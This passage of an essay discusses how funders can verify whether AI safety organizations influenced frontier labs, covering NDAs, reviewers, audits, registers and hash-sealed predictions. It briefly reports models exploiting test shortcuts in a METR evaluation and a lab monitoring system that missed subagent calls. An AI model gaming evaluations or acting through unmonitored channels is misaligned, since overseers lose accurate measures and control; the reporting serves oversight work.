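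FAR.AI, an AI safety research nonprofit, sells consulting to labs but limits its financial dependence on them. *We are committed to transparency* caps FAR.AI's revenue from for-profit AI developers, including charities acting for them, at 10% of its annual total. The cap doesn't reduce FAR.AI's dependence on labs for access to unreleased models.

FAR.AI keeps the right to publish insights that don't reveal confidential information, and reports that it has turned down contracts that would have restricted this right. It may hold back a vulnerability until the lab has fixed it, but it won't stay quiet to spare a company competitive harm. But it admits that its NDAs often prevent it from commenting publicly on its engagements, including tests of unreleased models. It refuses only to give up its freedom to comment on models that are already public. So its donors know that it can criticize a lab's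 products, but may never learn whether the lab took its advice. Outsiders also can't check its claim about refused contracts, because FAR.AI names neither the companies nor the clauses.

METR commits to disclosing in its assessments any conflict of interest it hasn't been able to mitigate. A two-person group would struggle to match the terms of METR's 2026 pilot, which gave the labs no editorial control.

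OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) asks evaluators to state exactly what claim a test supports and how they checked that the result was valid. In one of its examples, METR's test at first suggested that GPT-5.4 could handle tasks that take a person about 13 hours. The estimate fell to about 6 hours after reviewers found that some of the successes came from exploiting shortcuts in the tests. OpenAI wants reports to include such details "subject to any security or confidentiality concerns". The playbook doesn't discuss whether an evaluator may publish without a lab's approval, and it doesn't ask labs to report what they did after reading an evaluation.

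A funder could still borrow the playbook's main idea and ask what evidence supports each part of a claim. A policy document may be enough to show that a lab adopted a rule, but it would take something like an earlier email refusing the rule to suggest that the lab needed persuading.

None of these rules gives an organization the right to tell its funders what a lab did with its advice. A short contract clause could let the organization tell any funder who signs a confidentiality agreement which recommendations it made, which ones the lab adopted, and when. The lab could still keep its technical details secret and exclude funders with ties to its competitors. Foundations with lawyers would benefit most. A $500 donor would learn nothing unless the organization could also publish a sentence such as "a lab adopted two of our five recommendations this year".

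An organization that insists on such a clause may lose the work to one that doesn't, which is the best argument for a shared standard. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) makes the related argument that standardized terms would prevent companies from shopping for a favorable auditor. Funders could strengthen the standard by asking grantees to follow it, but if they asked for too much, labs might invite fewer outsiders.

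### A reviewer who signs the NDA

A lab that won't let an adviser talk to the adviser's funders might let a reviewer see the evidence. The lab and the funder would agree on the reviewer, who would sign the lab's NDA, read the adviser's memos and the lab's replies, and perhaps interview the manager who made the decision. The reviewer would then tell the funder only whether the adviser had influenced that decision. Brundage and colleagues point out that companies already routinely show sensitive information to financial auditors, possible buyers and the security testers they hire to break into their systems.

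The lab will want to know how much a verdict could reveal, so the parties should fix the possible answers before the reviewer starts. Four might be enough:

- The lab made the change, and its records show no plan to do so before the advice.
- The lab made the change, but it was already planning to.
- The lab did not make the change.
- The records don't settle the question.

The organization must also agree at the start that the funder will get the verdict, whatever it is. Otherwise funders would hear only about reviews that went well.

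In the earlier example, a silent organization had about a 20% chance of having had influence, and one insider's word raised that to 51%. If a reviewer confirmed 90% of true claims and 10% of false ones, a confirmation would raise the 20% to about 70%, and a failure to confirm would lower it to about 3%. These numbers are illustrative, and the 10% may be too low, because a lab's records rarely show what it would have done without the advice. The main advantage of a review over vouching is that an organization with no friends at the lab could also ask for one.

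A funder wouldn't need to review every claim, since random checks can deter bluffing if the consequences of a false claim are serious enough. If each review took two weeks of an expert's time and cost $20,000, the 32 checks in the earlier example would cost $640,000, less than 1% of the grants they protected. The larger burden might fall on the lab's staff, who would have to find old documents to help another organization's donors.

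The lab's lawyers may also object. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, warn that board minutes and incident reports may become subject to compelled disclosure once a company has shared them. The reviewer could read the documents in the lab's offices, on a company laptop, and take no copies. That would reduce the risk of leaks but might not satisfy a lab that expects to be sued.

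Suitable reviewers are hard to find. A program officer who recommended the original grant would want the claim confirmed. Staff at another safety organization understand the subject but compete for the same donors. A former lab employee knows which records to ask for but may still own shares in the lab. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial relationships and to wait before moving between labs and auditing, in either direction. Reviewers of influence claims could follow the same rules.

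*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) has a section on separating who pays from who evaluates. An adviser that paid for its own review would give the reviewer a reason to be lenient. If several funders shared the cost, the reviewer would have less reason to please any one organization, and the funders could pass the verdict on to small donors.

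### Why a safety audit doesn't settle the question

Brundage and colleagues propose that outside auditors with deep access to non-public information should verify labs' claims about safety and security. They define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much confidence an audit deserves. At AAL-1, the best of current practice, auditors rely heavily on information from the company. At AAL-2, they see more non-public information, depend less on the company's statements and look at risks across the whole organization. AAL-3 and AAL-4 aren't feasible yet, but at AAL-4 auditors could rule out material deception by the company.

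Even with an AAL-4 audit, a funder would learn only how good the lab's safeguards were, not what the lab would have done without an adviser. Two labs might both require two people to approve any copy of a model's weights, one because an adviser argued for the rule for a year and the other because its insurer demanded it. An auditor would rate the rule equally at both. A third lab, where an adviser had talked managers out of something reckless, might still have worse safeguards than either and get the lowest rating.

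Auditors could collect much of the evidence a funder needs, because they already read governance records and interview staff. They would have to ask when the lab first considered a rule and who suggested it. But the answers might not reach funders. Brundage and colleagues propose that boards, executives and sometimes regulators get the full report, while everyone else may get a summary or a redacted version. An adviser's donors would presumably be in the second group.

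They also want audit findings to expire when the assumptions behind them stop being true, since labs can change their systems within days. Findings about an adviser's influence should expire for the same reason. If a lab adopts a rule in January and quietly drops it in June, a confirmation from March is no longer a good reason to renew the adviser's grant.

### End dates and public registers

Much of what labs want to hide becomes less sensitive with time. For example, a competitor could use the release date of an upcoming model, but not that of last year's model. An organization can therefore ask for its duty of silence to end on a set date, even if the lab insists on strict secrecy until then.

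OpenAI's researcher wording has an end date, but its embargo on findings about unreleased models does not. A clause could end the embargo when the model is released or after 18 months, whichever comes first. If the information were still dangerous then, the lab would have to request an extension.

Donors who can't wait 18 months might split a grant, paying $300,000 now and promising another $200,000 if the evidence supports the claim when the restriction ends. This suits organizations that can cover salaries in the meantime, which small groups often can't.

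End dates are useful only if funders know about them, and funders could find them in a public register of agreements. Epoch AI has promised to disclose some of what such a register would list, namely sponsorship and data access. A fuller register would also include contracts that involve no money. An entry might read: "Frontier lab, name withheld until 2028. Advice on security policy. Signed May 2027. The lab may review drafts but not block them. No payment."

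With a register of confidentiality agreements, a donor could check whether a contract really prevents an organization from speaking and whether the organization habitually signs restrictive ones. But the register would show only that the organization had a relationship with a lab, not that it influenced the lab.

A register can also leak secrets, because if an organization lists its agreements as it signs them, people will conclude that it has none with the labs not listed. METR treats its lab relationships as confidential information, so it would probably object. The organization could update its register once a year and leave out agreements less than a year old, so that a missing entry wouldn't show whether it has a current agreement with a lab. It would also need the lab's consent, because OpenAI's supplier wording treats the terms of the agreement as confidential.

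The least informative register entry resembles a bare statement that an outside assessment took place, one of four levels of public disclosure that Charnock and colleagues describe. The other three are no information, a summary report and a detailed report. Charnock and colleagues warn that a bare statement can create a false sense of security, because readers may assume that a lab that took part has adequate safeguards.

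Even a bare statement that an assessment took place is useful when a lab can block the report. METR let companies leave its 2026 pilot without any public trace. Charnock and colleagues describe a different exit clause, under which the lab could block the findings but would still have to disclose the assessment's purpose and dates. If five labs disclosed assessments and only four reports appeared, readers would know which one was missing. They wouldn't know its findings, but journalists and funders could ask the lab why it had blocked the report.

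### Sealed statements

An organization that has to wait before publishing a claim can still prove when it made the claim by using a hash function, a public procedure that turns any text into a short string of characters. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, always returns 64 characters. The same text always gives the same string, and adding a single comma gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to recover the text from the string or to find a second text that produces the same string.

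An adviser could use it like this:

1. On March 3, 2027, the adviser writes: "Today we advised this lab to require two people to approve any copy of its weights. Its security lead told us that no such rule was planned. We expect one by December." The real statement would name the lab.
2. The adviser adds 32 random characters, runs the whole text through SHA-256, and publishes the 64-character result somewhere that records the date and doesn't allow edits.
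3. In October the lab announces the rule. The adviser still can't comment.
4. In March 2029 the adviser's duty of silence ends, and it publishes the text with the random characters. Anyone can run SHA-256 on them. If the 64 characters match, the adviser wrote that text no later than March 3, 2027.

The random characters prevent outsiders from guessing the text. Without them, if advisers used standard wording, five labs, 40 likely pieces of advice and 365 dates would make only 73,000 possible statements, and an ordinary computer could try them all in less than a second. With 32 random characters, each chosen from 16 symbols, a guesser would have to try up to 16^32 (about 3.4 × 10^38) endings for every statement.

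The method proves when the adviser sealed the prediction, but not that the adviser influenced the rule. The adviser might have sealed it after hearing that the rule was coming. Including the security lead's remark helps a little, because it commits the adviser to a statement that the lab could later contradict. Sealing an email from the lab at the same time would help more.

Organizations could also cheat by opening only the statements that turned out well. Suppose an adviser seals 20 predictions about changes at labs, and each has a 10% chance of coming true whatever the adviser does. The chance that at least one comes true is

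1 − 0.9^20 = 88%.

Suppose an adviser seals 20 predictions about what labs will do, each with a 10% chance of coming true by luck. A donor who sees only one successful prediction learns almost nothing about the adviser's influence. If the adviser has to open all 20 and only one or two came true, the donor can see that luck would do about as well. Luck alone would produce eight or more successes only about once in 2,400 times, assuming that the predictions are independent. If eight came true, the donor would still have to ask whether the adviser influenced the labs or merely knew what they were planning.

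The adviser should number its sealed statements, and funders should count any that it hasn't opened by the agreed date as failures. Publishing one statement on the first of every month makes this easier, and if the adviser seals "nothing to report" when there is nothing, outsiders can't work out from the dates when it visited a lab. Somebody also has to make sure that the adviser isn't sealing other predictions under another name, perhaps by keeping a single list with one account for each organization.

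If a lab claims that its weight-copying rules are a trade secret, the adviser may never be allowed to open its statement in public, and it would be unfair to count that as a failure. A reviewer who has signed the lab's NDA could instead open the statement in private and confirm that the text matches the published string.

A lab might not allow any of this. OpenAI's supplier wording requires approval before "any publication or disclosure", and lawyers could disagree about whether 64 unreadable characters disclose anything. An adviser should ask the lab before publishing its first sealed statement. Sealed statements cost almost nothing, so they suit small groups that can't afford a review. But they give donors who have to decide this year little more than a reason to expect evidence later.

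### Laws and the pledges of September 2026

Governments have started to require outside assessment of frontier labs, and Charnock and colleagues cite two examples. The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice commits its signatories to having qualified independent evaluators test their models. Illinois's SB 315 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework that describes, among other things, how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. It also requires them to hire a third party every year to audit their compliance.

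The passages that Charnock and colleagues quote require labs to give outsiders access, but don't give those outsiders a right to publish what they find. Mandatory audits also make influence harder to judge. If a lab has to hire an auditor every year, funders should compare the one it hired with the one it would have hired otherwise. They learn little about an auditor from a flaw that any competent auditor would have found.

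The labs have promised more access than these rules require. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a lab with access much like an employee's. He promised them ongoing access, desks, company laptops and permissions comparable to those of Anthropic's risk assessment teams. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then also committed to employee-like access.

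Amodei also proposed limits on redaction. As Charnock and colleagues describe them, the lab could remove information that is sensitive for security or commercial reasons, legally privileged, or confidential to a third party, but could not remove a finding just because it was unfavorable. This is close to SecureBio's rule. But "commercially sensitive" could cover most of what a lab knows about training its models. Altman's pledge, as Charnock and colleagues report it, concerns access, not publication.

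Embedded evaluators would be well placed to observe influence. During METR's three weeks at Anthropic in March, its researcher discovered that the monitoring system ignored subagent calls, the tasks that an AI agent hands to helper agents. Charnock and colleagues report that Anthropic fixed the bug less than 24 hours after METR identified it. Anthropic's staff might have found the bug themselves a month later, but it is unlikely that they were already about to fix it that day. A public report that dates both the warning and the fix gives donors better evidence of influence than almost anything an adviser could tell them in private.

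With continuous access, evaluators could also check whether a fix was still working six months later. Outsiders can already do something similar using repeated reviews. On October 20 and November 5, METR published reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, and a donor can compare those reviews with the recommendations METR made in the spring.

Charnock and colleagues recommend that evaluators publish detailed reports at least every quarter, including recommendations that the lab hasn't yet addressed. They also want the lab to publish which recommendations it will adopt and when, why it declined the others, and regular updates on its progress. OpenAI's gpt-oss model card did part of this once. If labs did it routinely, and named the organization behind each recommendation, donors would no longer have to rely on an evaluator's claim that a lab had acted. Charnock and colleagues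 do not report that either chief executive has promised to do this.

If funders counted adopted recommendations, an evaluator could raise its score by recommending whatever the lab already planned to do. Funders would also have to look at how difficult each recommendation was to carry out and whether the lab had resisted it at first.

Charnock and colleagues also suggest that a named senior employee should be accountable for the lab's response, and that serious or unresolved concerns should go to the board or another oversight body. This would leave records that a reviewer could consult later. These arrangements would help informal advisers less, because they have no report to publish and no recommendations for the lab to answer. Some might ask to send their suggestions through the same employee, but an adviser whose influence depends on quiet conversations may not want a written record of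 them.

### Which remedy fits which problem

| Remedy | Problem it solves | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on redaction (AEF-1, as SecureBio applies it) | A lab cuts findings because they are unfavorable | Who decides when a finding is both unfavorable and confidential |
| Right to publish and a revenue cap (FAR.AI) | A lab's contract or money stops an organization from criticizing its public models | Whether the lab took private advice |
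| Clause allowing confidential reports to funders | An organization can't tell its donors what a lab did | Small donors still see little; no published standard discussed here includes it |
| Reviewer inside the NDA | A funder can't check a claim, and the organization knows no insider | Needs the lab's consent; records may not show what it would have done anyway |
| Safety audit | Nobody outside can check a lab's own safety claims | Whose advice, if anyone's, improved the safeguards |
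| End date for an embargo | Silence continues after the secret has lost its value | Trade secrets; grants that funders must decide sooner |
| Public register of agreements | A funder can't tell whether a contract really requires silence, or who is paying | Whether the lab listened |
| Exit clause that discloses the assessment's purpose and dates | A lab withdraws after bad findings and nobody notices | What the findings were |
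| Sealed statement | An organization could invent or improve its prediction afterwards | Cause; selective opening, unless funders count every statement |
| Embedded evaluators with regular public reports | Outsiders can't see what a lab changed after a warning | Evidence that the lab calls commercially sensitive |
| Published response from the lab | A donor has only the evaluator's word that the lab acted | Whether the lab had already planned the change |
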